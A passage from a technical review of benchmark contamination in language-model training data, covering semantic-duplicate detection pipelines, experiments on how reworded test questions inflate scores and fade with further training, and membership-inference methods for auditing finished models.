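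Yang and colleagues also ran their method on public training sets, retrieving only the closest item for each benchmark question. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by a language model, they found rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of Python functions. They also found rewordings of 79 test problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH in MATH's own training set.

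NVIDIA now uses a more elaborate version for its Nemotron fine-tuning data. The software splits both the training example and the benchmark question into overlapping 512-byte chunks and takes the highest cosine similarity between any two chunks, so a question inside a long text can still score highly. It also measures overlap in 8-word and 13-word runs. For each question, it keeps the 20 training examples with the best combined score, plus the top two on each measure. It then sends the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, any of these with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 or at least half of the question's word runs.

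The judge picks one of six labels. Four count as contamination: a direct copy, a paraphrase, "answer leakage" (solving the training problem yields the benchmark's answer) and "method leakage" (the same method solves both problems, but their details or numbers differ). The other two labels cover pairs that share only a topic or style, and unrelated pairs. The judge also rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the example would give, and NVIDIA removes examples that have a contamination label and a rating of 3 or 4.

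This search matched a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, but found no matches for eight mostly recent benchmarks. Some of the MATH-500 matches were Chinese translations with a different last step, such as asking for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Such an example shares almost no n-grams with the benchmark question, but a model trained on it still learns the answer.

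### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Developers rarely publish enough data for outsiders to run such a search. Olmo 3 is an exception, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched its training data for semantic duplicates of four benchmarks. The 260 gigabytes of text they searched included a 1% sample of the pretraining data that preserved the corpus's mix of sources. They computed embeddings with llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which ranked second on a public leaderboard of embedding models at the time, and compared every benchmark item with every text.

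Two of the benchmarks contain programming problems, with short Python exercises in MBPP and harder competition problems in CodeForces. For each problem and each of five training datasets, the researchers took the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity to the problem, then selected either the top 100 or a random 100 of these. Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified each pair of problem and text. For the pairs Flash flagged, the larger Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether the text supplied the algorithm the problem needs.

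The top 100 matches included at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. The paper's appendix gives the CodeForces figure as 77.5%. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

The number of matches they checked per question made a large difference. The closest match was itself a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so retrieving one item per question, as Yang and colleagues did, would have missed most of the affected problems. For MBPP, the closest match was enough about 90% of the time.

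The researchers found few or no semantic duplicates for the other two benchmarks. For MuSR, which consists of long stories such as murder mysteries, no text had a similarity much above 0.4, and they found no duplicates of any kind. For ZebraLogic, they found only a few semantic duplicates besides the exact copies. The high figures therefore come from two programming benchmarks, one of which consists of exercises that many beginners' courses also set.

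To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs labelled as the same task and up to 5.5% of those labelled as non-duplicates. It was weaker on partial matches, where the benchmark problem is a special case or a component of the training problem. It missed 30.4% of these for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. The samples were small, and the 30.4% is 7 of 23 pairs.

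Spiesberger and colleagues regard their prevalence figures as lower bounds because the judge misses some duplicates and others must lie outside the top matches. That seems right for CodeForces, particularly as they searched so little of the pretraining data. Some overcounting is also possible, since a judge that checks hundreds of pairs per problem has many chances to accept a wrong one. They used a second judge to try to catch those errors.

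### Published pipelines on the same pairs

The researchers then rebuilt several developers' decontamination pipelines and ran them on the confirmed pairs. They added some standard techniques for comparison, including two designed for computer code. The table shows the share of pairs that each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50-character substring | 6.52% | 0.27% |
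| GPT-3, 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings with a cut-off of 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Claude Opus 4.5's low figure is unsurprising because its 20-gram rule requires a longer run of unchanged text than the other rules. The code embedding result is more informative because embeddings compare content instead of wording, yet they did no better than the wording rules when used with a fixed threshold and no judge.

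The Olmo team had already removed benchmark copies with its own wording check, so the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues found were mostly ones that such a check misses. The miss rates therefore don't apply to contamination in general. The same pipelines would have removed a much larger share of the duplicates in a raw corpus full of exact copies. The comparison does show that running a second developer's wording rule after the first catches few additional pairs. The results also depend on counting all of these pairs as duplicates.

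### Should a shared algorithm count as contamination?

Because Spiesberger and colleagues ask only whether a training item teaches enough to solve the benchmark item, their duplicates include more general tasks and different tasks with the same solution. They sorted all 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs by type:

| Training item compared with benchmark item | CodeForces | MBPP |
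|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

A person who compared the two texts in most of the CodeForces pairs would see two different problems, so these pairs are not copies in the ordinary sense.

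There is still a good argument for counting two competition problems as duplicates when they need the same algorithm but tell different stories, such as one about cakes and one about permutations. The hard part is usually finding the algorithm. If a model has trained on one of the problems, solving the other no longer shows that it can find the algorithm by itself. The researchers' fine-tuning experiments also support counting them, since merely similar items did not produce the gains that duplicates could.

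The definition looks much less reasonable for MBPP. Besides the list-flattening exercise, MBPP has one that asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function in another programming language that applies the usual formula. Any collection of code large enough to teach programming will contain functions like these. A developer who removed them all would delete examples of the basic programming skills that MBPP is meant to test. Every MBPP problem has a duplicate, perhaps more because the exercises are so ordinary than because of any leak.

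Having seen common functions in training is a serious objection to a score cited as evidence that a model can solve problems unlike those it has seen, but not to one cited as evidence that it can write common functions. People more often cite CodeForces scores as evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, so the broad definition is easier to defend for those scores.

The judging also seems to have been looser than the definition. The second judge was told to decide whether the training problem gives significant insight into a major part of the benchmark problem, which is a weaker requirement than giving enough to solve it. One published example pairs a CodeForces problem about the shortest string that contains two others in different ways with a training problem about trimming two strings until they are equal. That pair is labelled "superset", which the researchers define as a training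 item that solves only part of the benchmark item.

The wording checks still miss most duplicates if only restatements of the same problem count, whether nearly verbatim, reworded or translated into another natural or programming language. These restatements make up the first four rows of the table, or 27.1% of the CodeForces pairs (about 312 of 1,150). All the pipelines together removed 125 pairs, or 10.87%. Even if all 125 were restatements, the pipelines missed at least 60% of the restatements. The same calculation for MBPP gives a minimum of about 98%.

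Other researchers use different criteria for contamination. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test problem about the ages of three relatives that differs from a training problem only in its names and numbers. They left open whether that is contamination. NVIDIA's judge could label such a pair as method leakage, which leads to removal if the advantage seems large enough. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of decontamination for reinforcement-learning data, describes a rule based on the labels "same", "subsumes", "variant" and "different". Among the pairs its judge has labelled, the rule flags those marked "same" or "subsumes" and any whose texts are nearly identical. A problem with new numbers would probably be labelled a variant and stay in the data.

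With so little agreement on what counts as contamination, a single contamination rate is hard to interpret. If developers report separate counts for restated problems, more general problems and shared methods, readers can apply their own definition.

### Where retrieval and judging fail

Embeddings often place questions on the same topic as close together as real duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for matches to ZebraLogic questions, most of the close matches that weren't exact copies were much easier puzzles of the same type. About 40% of the MBPP matches they sampled from the top 0.1% were duplicates. Deleting everything above a similarity threshold would have removed a lot of ordinary training material.

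A threshold high enough to avoid that can leave in training text that closely resembles test questions. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) prepared a dataset without using a judge, to train a fact-checking model. They removed a training claim if its similarity to a test claim reached 0.7 by MinHash or 0.90 by cosine. To remove repeats within the training set, they used a cosine threshold of 0.70. A training claim with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to another training claim therefore counted as a duplicate, but one that similar to a test claim could stay. For a fair test, the stricter threshold should apply to comparisons with test claims.

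*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives the most detailed figures on what a full pipeline catches. NVIDIA's researchers altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has long descriptions of computer tasks, and GPQA Diamond, which has short multiple-choice science questions. They altered the questions in 13 ways, each at four strengths, and checked how many altered versions the pipeline could trace to their source. They used unaltered questions from similar benchmarks as the unrelated items.

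On Terminal-Bench, word overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered questions, embeddings alone found 61.2% and the judge alone found 87.5%, none of them with a false match. Across both benchmarks the judge made one false match in 12,763 unrelated items. The combined pipeline's recall varied with the type of change:

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
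| Paraphrase by a language model | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation by a language model | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| More abstract version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Missing words | 67.1% | 55.3% |

A modern judge can thus catch plain paraphrases fairly easily, even though they defeat an n-gram rule. Abstract versions are harder to catch, which is consistent with the Gemini judge's trouble with partial matches. Some of these misses may not be real errors, because the test counted every altered question as a copy, even when the strongest changes had left too little of the original to identify it.

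The figures probably overstate what the pipeline finds in real training data. In the test, the pipeline searched only a few thousand altered questions. In a real dataset, many more texts on the same topic may rank above a distant rewording and keep it from reaching the judge. Retrieving more candidates per question reduces this problem, as the CodeForces results show, but requires more judgements.

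Those judgements are not the main expense. With 725 programming problems, five datasets and 100 candidates from each, Spiesberger and colleagues needed about 362,500 judgements for each sampling method. At 0.04 cents each, they would cost $145, although reasoning about long competition problems costs more. The researchers also trained two smaller models to reproduce the judge's labels. On pairs held back from training, these models found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP ones, with a precision of about 97%. The researchers suggest that an open model of this kind could replace similarity thresholds.

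Embedding a whole pretraining corpus takes more compute. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight GPUs to embed text that came nearly all from the 1% sample, so the full corpus would take roughly 100 times as long, or about 38,000 GPU-hours. That was beyond their budget, but it is a modest expense for a company that trains large models, and a smaller embedding model would reduce it. NVIDIA's embedding model has 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for theirs. But NVIDIA describes its search only for fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, which is a small fraction of a model's training data.

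### Removing matches and reporting them

Once a developer has a list of matches, removing them is easy. The K2 team deletes the whole document instead of only the matching passage, so no answer is left behind without its question. *Rufus-Air* removed 658 training examples, including every borderline case, although only 58 were confirmed as contaminated. Losing 600 examples that may be clean does little harm to a large dataset, so it is better to remove doubtful cases, at least when the definition of a duplicate is narrow. Under the broad definition, removal could delete much of the data on whole topics.

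The search should come before any translation or rewriting, for the same reason that deduplication should. *MultiSynt/MT* ran an n-gram search on its English source documents and flagged 34,969 of them for each target language, but it used the filtered version only for a training experiment. The translated corpus it released, which covers 36 languages, is not decontaminated. An n-gram search of that corpus for English benchmark questions will find hardly any of the translated copies. To find them, a developer would have to search with multilingual embeddings or trace each translation to its English source.

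Published reports differ widely in what they claim from a wording search. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for preparing pretraining data, reports an n-gram search of about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks. The search flagged 243 documents for removal, and *FLUX* calls the remaining training inputs "contamination-free". The search supports only the narrower claim that no remaining document shares enough wording with those nine benchmarks to be flagged.

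## How much missed copies change a model and its scores

The checks described so far leave some reworded copies in the training data. Finding the rest would cost money and remove some useful text, so it is only worth doing if reworded copies give a model an advantage it shouldn't have.

A thorough rewording may do little to make a model memorise text and still raise a benchmark score without a matching rise in ability.

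### When a translation acts like a repeat

Kazdan and colleagues compared a model's gradients to measure how much a reworded document acts as a repeat, or "effective duplicate". A gradient is the set of changes to the model's parameters that would help it predict a text better.

They took 1,000 English web documents and made six altered versions of each. Three were machine translations into Chinese, French and German. The other three had random wrong characters, missing words or odd capital letters. They then computed the gradients in models of varying ability and compared each document with its altered versions and with unrelated English documents.

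Altered versions acted more like repeats in the stronger models, because in the weaker ones surface features such as language and capitalisation largely determined the gradient's direction. The same change happened within a single training run. At first, gradients separated altered versions from unrelated documents barely better than chance. The separation improved with training, and larger models reached a given level of separation in fewer steps.

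Developers often try out a dataset on small models first, and those trials could miss repetition that is costly for a large one.

### Effective sample size

Kazdan and colleagues also derived a formula for how much independent training signal a stream of documents contains. Suppose that training draws $n$ documents from $K$ equally common meanings, each of which can appear in many wordings. Let $\rho$ be the average similarity between the gradients of two wordings of the same meaning, after subtracting the part of the gradient that all documents share. At $\rho=0$ the second wording is as good as a new document, and at $\rho=1$ it is a plain repeat. The effective sample size is

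$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

The fraction $(n-1)/K$ is the average number of other documents in the stream that share a given document's meaning. Each counts as $\rho$ of a repeat.

With 10 million documents drawn from 1 million meanings, every document has about ten others with the same meaning. The formula then gives these values:

| $\rho$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million |
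| 0.1 | 5 million |
| 0.5 | 1.7 million |
| 1 | 0.9 million |

Adding documents with the same meanings soon stops helping, because the effective size cannot exceed $K/\rho$. At $\rho=0.5$, doubling the stream to 20 million documents raises the effective size only from 1.67 million to 1.82 million. The table also fits the earlier finding that rewritten text is more useful than repetition, since any $\rho$ below 1 leaves some new signal in each rewording.

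If some meanings are more common than others, $K$ becomes $1/\sum_z w_z^2$, where $w_z$ is the share of the stream with meaning $z$. Large groups dominate this sum. A single meaning that fills 1% of the stream keeps $K$ below 10,000, however varied the other 99% is. This is another reason to remove the largest groups of template pages first.

The formula makes the idealised assumption that any two wordings of a meaning are equally similar and that different meanings share nothing. In the training runs behind it, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so every repeat was an exact copy, not a rewording. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, and they describe exact repeats as a worst case.

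In those runs, the smallest models did about as well as the usual trend predicts, even with a small pool. Larger ones fell further and further behind models of the same size trained on fresh documents. After fitting three constants in their formula, the researchers could predict the models' error on new text to within 0.8% on average. These results are good evidence that repetition harms larger models more, but they don't show how much harm rewordings do. The 5 million and 1.7 million in the table are examples calculated from the formula, not measurements of a real corpus.

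### Remembering the words

A model trained on an exact copy of a test can learn its wording without learning anything that helps on a reworded version. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of various sizes on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. At about 100 copies, their accuracy on it jumped to near its maximum.

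The researchers then changed only the wording of the problems in one version of the test and only the numbers in another. Accuracy on both fell to that of an uncontaminated model, practically zero. These models had learned to continue a familiar text and couldn't produce the same answer when the question looked different.

Yang and colleagues got a very different result with a much larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which gained 31 points on the original questions after training on reworded versions. Kazdan and colleagues' gradients suggest that size is part of the reason. But the Llama model had also finished pretraining before it saw any rewordings, and its test was multiple choice, while the small models had to write out solutions. The comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

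Copies that keep most of a passage's wording still help a model memorise it. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100 invented passages of about 100 tokens into books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. Their score is the probability that a test based on the model's predictions ranks one of these passages above a similar one the model had never seen, so 0.5 is chance.

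| Copies in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, identical | 0.90 |
| Ten, nine of them with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten, nine of them with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

The altered copies helped the model remember the original even when about a third of the tokens were replaced. Such near-duplicates are common in real data, so the effect is not limited to invented passages. Almost 30% of the repeated passages the researchers collected from The Pile, a widely used training corpus, also had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens replaced.

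Shilov and de Montjoye report in a later article, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, that an altered copy can contribute up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact one. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* gives the contribution as 60% to 80% of an exact copy's when a tenth of the content is changed.

MinHash misses many copies of this kind. Changing ten words in a 104-word document can lower its Jaccard similarity to the original to about 0.33, and FineWeb's setting flags only about 0.2% of pairs at that level. Deduplication therefore gives less protection against memorisation of private or copyrighted text than a developer who relies on it might assume.

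Thorough rewordings are less of a concern for memorisation, which Shilov and de Montjoye found depends mostly on shared wording rather than shared meaning. The small models' failure on reworded MATH problems agrees with this. But a reworded benchmark question can still teach a model the answer or the method, which is enough to answer the original without reciting it.

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

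Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training on semantic duplicates of benchmark questions. They randomly split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half (the "seen" half), and tested it on the original questions from both halves. A model that merely remembers answers should improve only on the seen half. An equal gain on the "unseen" half means that the model has learned something about the benchmark as a whole.

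They also paired each benchmark with a control, a related test free of the suspected contamination, to show whether a gain carries over. The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR (murder mysteries and other stories), ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and HumanEval for MBPP (Python exercises). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The ranges for MuSR cover three ways of generating the duplicates.

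| Training items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, most heavily altered | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1, 50.4 |
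| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised scores as much as exact copies did, and the seen and unseen halves of the benchmark both gained about 20 points. The model can't have recalled answers to the unseen half, so it must have become better at MuSR's kind of puzzle. Some of that improvement probably came from the worked answers in the training examples. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote those answers, and the researchers found that gains were larger when a better model wrote them.

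The flat control score is only weak evidence that the new skill was narrow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective before the fine-tuning, and guessing gives about 24%. A model that can hardly do a test may show no improvement on it even if its reasoning has improved. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control, because it consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

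On ZebraLogic, by contrast, paraphrases barely helped, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. The researchers tentatively suggest that these puzzles, and the teacher's reasoning about them, differed too much from the test's form. The starting score is also doubtful, because the model had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, which may have raised it. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were therefore not new to the model.

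The MBPP results look most like ordinary learning. Exact copies added 17 points on the seen half, almost nothing on the unseen half and nothing on HumanEval. Semantic duplicates added less on the seen half, but scores also rose by 7 points on the unseen half and by nearly 12 on HumanEval. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gain on the unseen half could be partly chance, while the HumanEval gain is harder to attribute to chance. MBPP was also already contaminated, since Olmo 3's training data contained semantic duplicates of every test item.

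### Duplicates or just practice?

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the real, non-duplicate training texts whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark items. Accuracy on MuSR and MBPP hardly changed, and accuracy on ZebraLogic fell to 22.9%. They conclude that the duplicates, rather than general similarity of topic, caused the gains.

This comparison is limited for MuSR because even the closest texts found in the earlier search did not resemble MuSR problems. It remains possible that any set of MuSR-style puzzles would help, even though these texts did not.

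The unseen half is a better test of that possibility, because none of the training puzzles duplicated its questions. Accuracy on it still rose by 20 points. Practice with the right kind of puzzle seems to account for nearly all of the gain in this experiment. Removing only duplicates of individual test questions would leave such practice puzzles in the training data.

### A more realistic amount

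Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment with duplicates at the rate they had estimated for real data. About 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP exercise had been real duplicates, so they estimated roughly 4 duplicates of any given exercise per 10,000 training examples.

They applied this rate to MuSR. From 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, they replaced 500 with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR questions, four for each, and kept the other 125 questions unseen. They trained three base models for ten passes through the data and compared them with the same models trained on clean examples. These are the contaminated models' leads, in percentage points:

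| Model | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but the result for Olmo 3 is fragile. After five passes, its contaminated and clean versions did equally well on the unseen half, and part of the later gap came from the clean version falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The results for the two Qwen models are firmer evidence. Only their developer can inspect their earlier training data, but both runs in each pair started from the same model, so any earlier contamination affected both.

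On the unseen half, exact copies raised the Qwen models' scores about as much as semantic duplicates did. Exact copies gave Olmo 3 no gain, although the difference between the two kinds of copy wasn't significant. A check that removes every exact copy but leaves the rewordings may therefore do little to prevent this kind of score gain.

The rate is not realistic for every benchmark. It comes from MBPP, whose exercises are very common, whereas the search found no MuSR duplicates. The experiment also added duplicates of all 125 questions at once, so one training example in 20 was a MuSR puzzle, and over ten passes the model was trained on some form of each question 40 times. That amount is plausible for a benchmark whose problems also appear in textbooks or in a developer's synthetic data, but it is far more than a new benchmark would get from a few leaked questions.

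### What further training erases

The fine-tuning experiments tested the models soon after they had seen the duplicates. A model has much more time to forget copies it sees early in pretraining. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting with exact copies of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They added some questions to the training data between 4 and 144 times and left out 10,000 others for comparison.

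The study measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At one Chinchilla, a 774-million-parameter model correctly answered 49% of the questions it hadn't seen and 65% of those it had seen four times. This effect shrank with more training data. For a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of each question raised the score by 18 points at two Chinchillas but had no measurable effect at 15.

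The researchers tested how quickly the effect fades by putting all the copies into one stretch of training, between the first and second Chinchilla. After one more Chinchilla of clean text, every level of contamination still raised accuracy. After five more, even questions repeated 144 times had no advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment with the same questions. The effect also faded there, but 144 repeats still had a statistically significant effect after five further Chinchillas.

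Bordt and colleagues also tested the larger OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They took a partly trained version and trained it four times on each question from four benchmarks, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After they ran 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that makes the training algorithm shrink every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate at step $i$ is $\gamma_i$ and the weight decay is $\lambda$, the direct contribution of an update made at step $t_1$ has shrunk by step $t_2$ to the fraction

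$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update is left in the weights after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, the effect of contamination disappeared faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues use the fraction as a rough upper limit on how much of the effect remains in training runs they can't repeat. By this measure, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. These are only estimates, because an early update can still affect a model indirectly by changing the course of later training.

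Forgetting depends on fresh data. When the researchers kept training on the same 100 million tokens, the model's advantage on the contaminated questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Copies spread evenly through training also had a stronger lasting effect than copies bunched at the beginning or end. Web duplicates would often be spread out this way because developers usually shuffle their data.

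These results all concern exact copies in pretraining, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues left out rewordings because the models they could train from scratch were too small to make much use of them. What a model learns from a rewording may also last longer than what it learns from an exact copy. Similar problems elsewhere in the training data reinforce a method for solving that type of problem, but nothing else in the data reinforces the exact text of one question.

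Schaeffer and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's training problems, which developers are free to use. Models that had seen more than ten copies of the test set got worse at predicting its solutions. On versions of the test problems with new numbers, the fine-tuning improved predictions in 14 of 17 cases. The models were losing the memorised text while getting better at the type of problem.

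How much a copy affects the final score therefore depends heavily on when it enters training. A few exact copies early in a long pretraining run will probably have little effect. If the same copies appear in the fine-tuning data or near the end of pretraining, their effect has little time to fade. This makes NVIDIA's decision to focus its search on fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data easier to defend, and a developer who can't search everything should start there. It is less clear that early rewordings are safe to ignore, because these experiments didn't test them.

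### Learning, or an inflated score?

One can reasonably argue that gains like those on MuSR aren't a fault, since a model that improves on unseen puzzles has learned something. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection, that developers may no longer aim for models that can handle tasks unlike their training data and may prefer to include every common task in that data. The usefulness of current models suggests that this can work even if what the models learn is fairly narrow.

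Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a valid aim, but say that anyone who pursues it should state openly that the test is no longer separate from the training data, because people reading a benchmark score usually assume the two are separate. They also doubt that filling the gaps between known examples, no matter how well a model does it, is always as good as handling something new.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that a benchmark score mixes skill at a particular exam with the ability to handle new tasks, and that people who use scores to choose or buy models treat the whole score as a measure of that ability. Because leaderboards also reward exam skill, developers have a reason to train for it.

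Song and colleagues' experimental evidence is weak. They had models answer 100 multiple-choice questions from notes made by other copies of the same model. Some models did better when the notes were deliberately incomplete and noisy than when they were faithful, which the researchers take as a sign that the notes had revived memories of the benchmark. But the noisy condition often combined several sets of notes, which may have helped in other ways, and with 100 questions a difference of a few points could be chance. The distinction between the two abilities is still useful and doesn't depend on this experiment.

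On MBPP, the argument for ordinary learning is the stronger one. Training on semantic duplicates also improved the model's performance on a different set of programming problems, as good teaching material should. This is another reason not to delete such exercises.

MuSR is harder to judge. The rise from 66% to 87% is a real improvement for someone who needs a model to solve puzzles of that type. But there is no evidence that the 87% measures reasoning in general, because the only related test was too hard for the model to show a change. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against using their results to dismiss progress in AI, since they regard the gains as partly shallow but not illusory.

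People are most likely to be misled when they compare models. In the more realistic experiment, including 500 puzzles among 10,000 training examples raised the model's score by about 10 points on questions it hadn't seen. Two models 10 points apart on MuSR may therefore differ only in how much they were trained on such puzzles.

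## Testing a finished model for contamination

An independent auditor or a customer usually has access to a model but not to its training data, so they can't run any of the searches described so far. They can only give the model texts and study its output. They might measure the probability the model assigns to a benchmark question, check whether it responds differently to a reworded version, or see whether it scores lower on a newly written test of the same difficulty.

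Cheng and colleagues sort detection methods by the access they need. White-box methods need the training data or the model's internals, gray-box methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and black-box methods need only its answers. Anyone who can download a model can compute its token probabilities, but a company that sells access to a model might not reveal them.

| Test | Needed from the model | Needed from elsewhere |
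|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | Usually token probabilities | Similar texts that the model has not seen |
| Original and reworded questions | Token probabilities, or answers alone if the test compares accuracy | A good rewording of each question |
| Original and new questions | Answers | New questions of equal difficulty, or other models that show the difference in difficulty |

### How probable the model finds a text

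A membership test tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts it trains on, so the simplest test measures the model's loss on the text:

$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text, but many unseen texts also have a low loss because they are easy to predict.

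Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability. Suppose a model gives eight of a text's ten tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other two a probability of 0.01, and gives every token of a second text a probability of 0.37. The loss is about 1.0 for both texts. But the average log-probability of the two least likely tokens is −4.6 for the first text and −1.0 for the second, so Min-K% with K set to 20 would identify the second as the one the model had probably seen.

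Another correction is to compare the model's loss with that of a reference model that has not seen the text. If both losses are low, the low loss is weak evidence that the tested model was trained on the text. The strongest tests of this kind require training many reference models, which takes a lot of compute.

Researchers usually score these tests by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the measure Shilov and colleagues used for their invented passages. The curve plots the share of seen items that a test flags against the share of unseen items that it wrongly flags, at each threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect test. If three seen items score 9, 7 and 4 and three unseen ones score 8, 5 and 2, the seen item scores higher in six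 of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

A test with a respectable AUROC can still be of little use for judging single questions. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.7 that wrongly flags only 1% of unseen items will correctly flag about 6% of the seen ones.

Membership tests try to tell whether a model was trained on a given text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried them on language models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in most settings the tests barely beat guessing. One reason is that these models train on a huge amount of text and go through it only a few times, so a single text leaves little trace. The tests were also very sensitive to small changes in a text, so they are a poor way to look for reworded copies.

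Reference models helped only a little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text to test models of up to a billion parameters. The attacks did better than chance, but their AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a membership test that needs only the model's text output, not token probabilities. On five open models, it did about as well as advanced probability-based tests, though those tests are themselves fairly weak.

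### Pooling the evidence from many questions

A test that is nearly useless on one question can still work on a thousand questions together, because small differences add up. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests work on language models only when they combine many documents. This suits auditors, who usually want to check a whole benchmark.

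LLM Dataset Inference computes several membership scores for each text in a suspect set and in a reference set of unseen texts. It uses half of the texts to learn how to combine the scores into one. It then tests whether the suspect texts in the other half score higher than the reference texts by more than chance would explain.

This method works only if the two sets are otherwise alike. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied it to OLMo 2, whose training data is public. It correctly showed that all three sizes of the model had trained on GSM8K's training questions. But it also flagged the training questions of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 had not trained on. These false positives probably arose because a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in style or difficulty.

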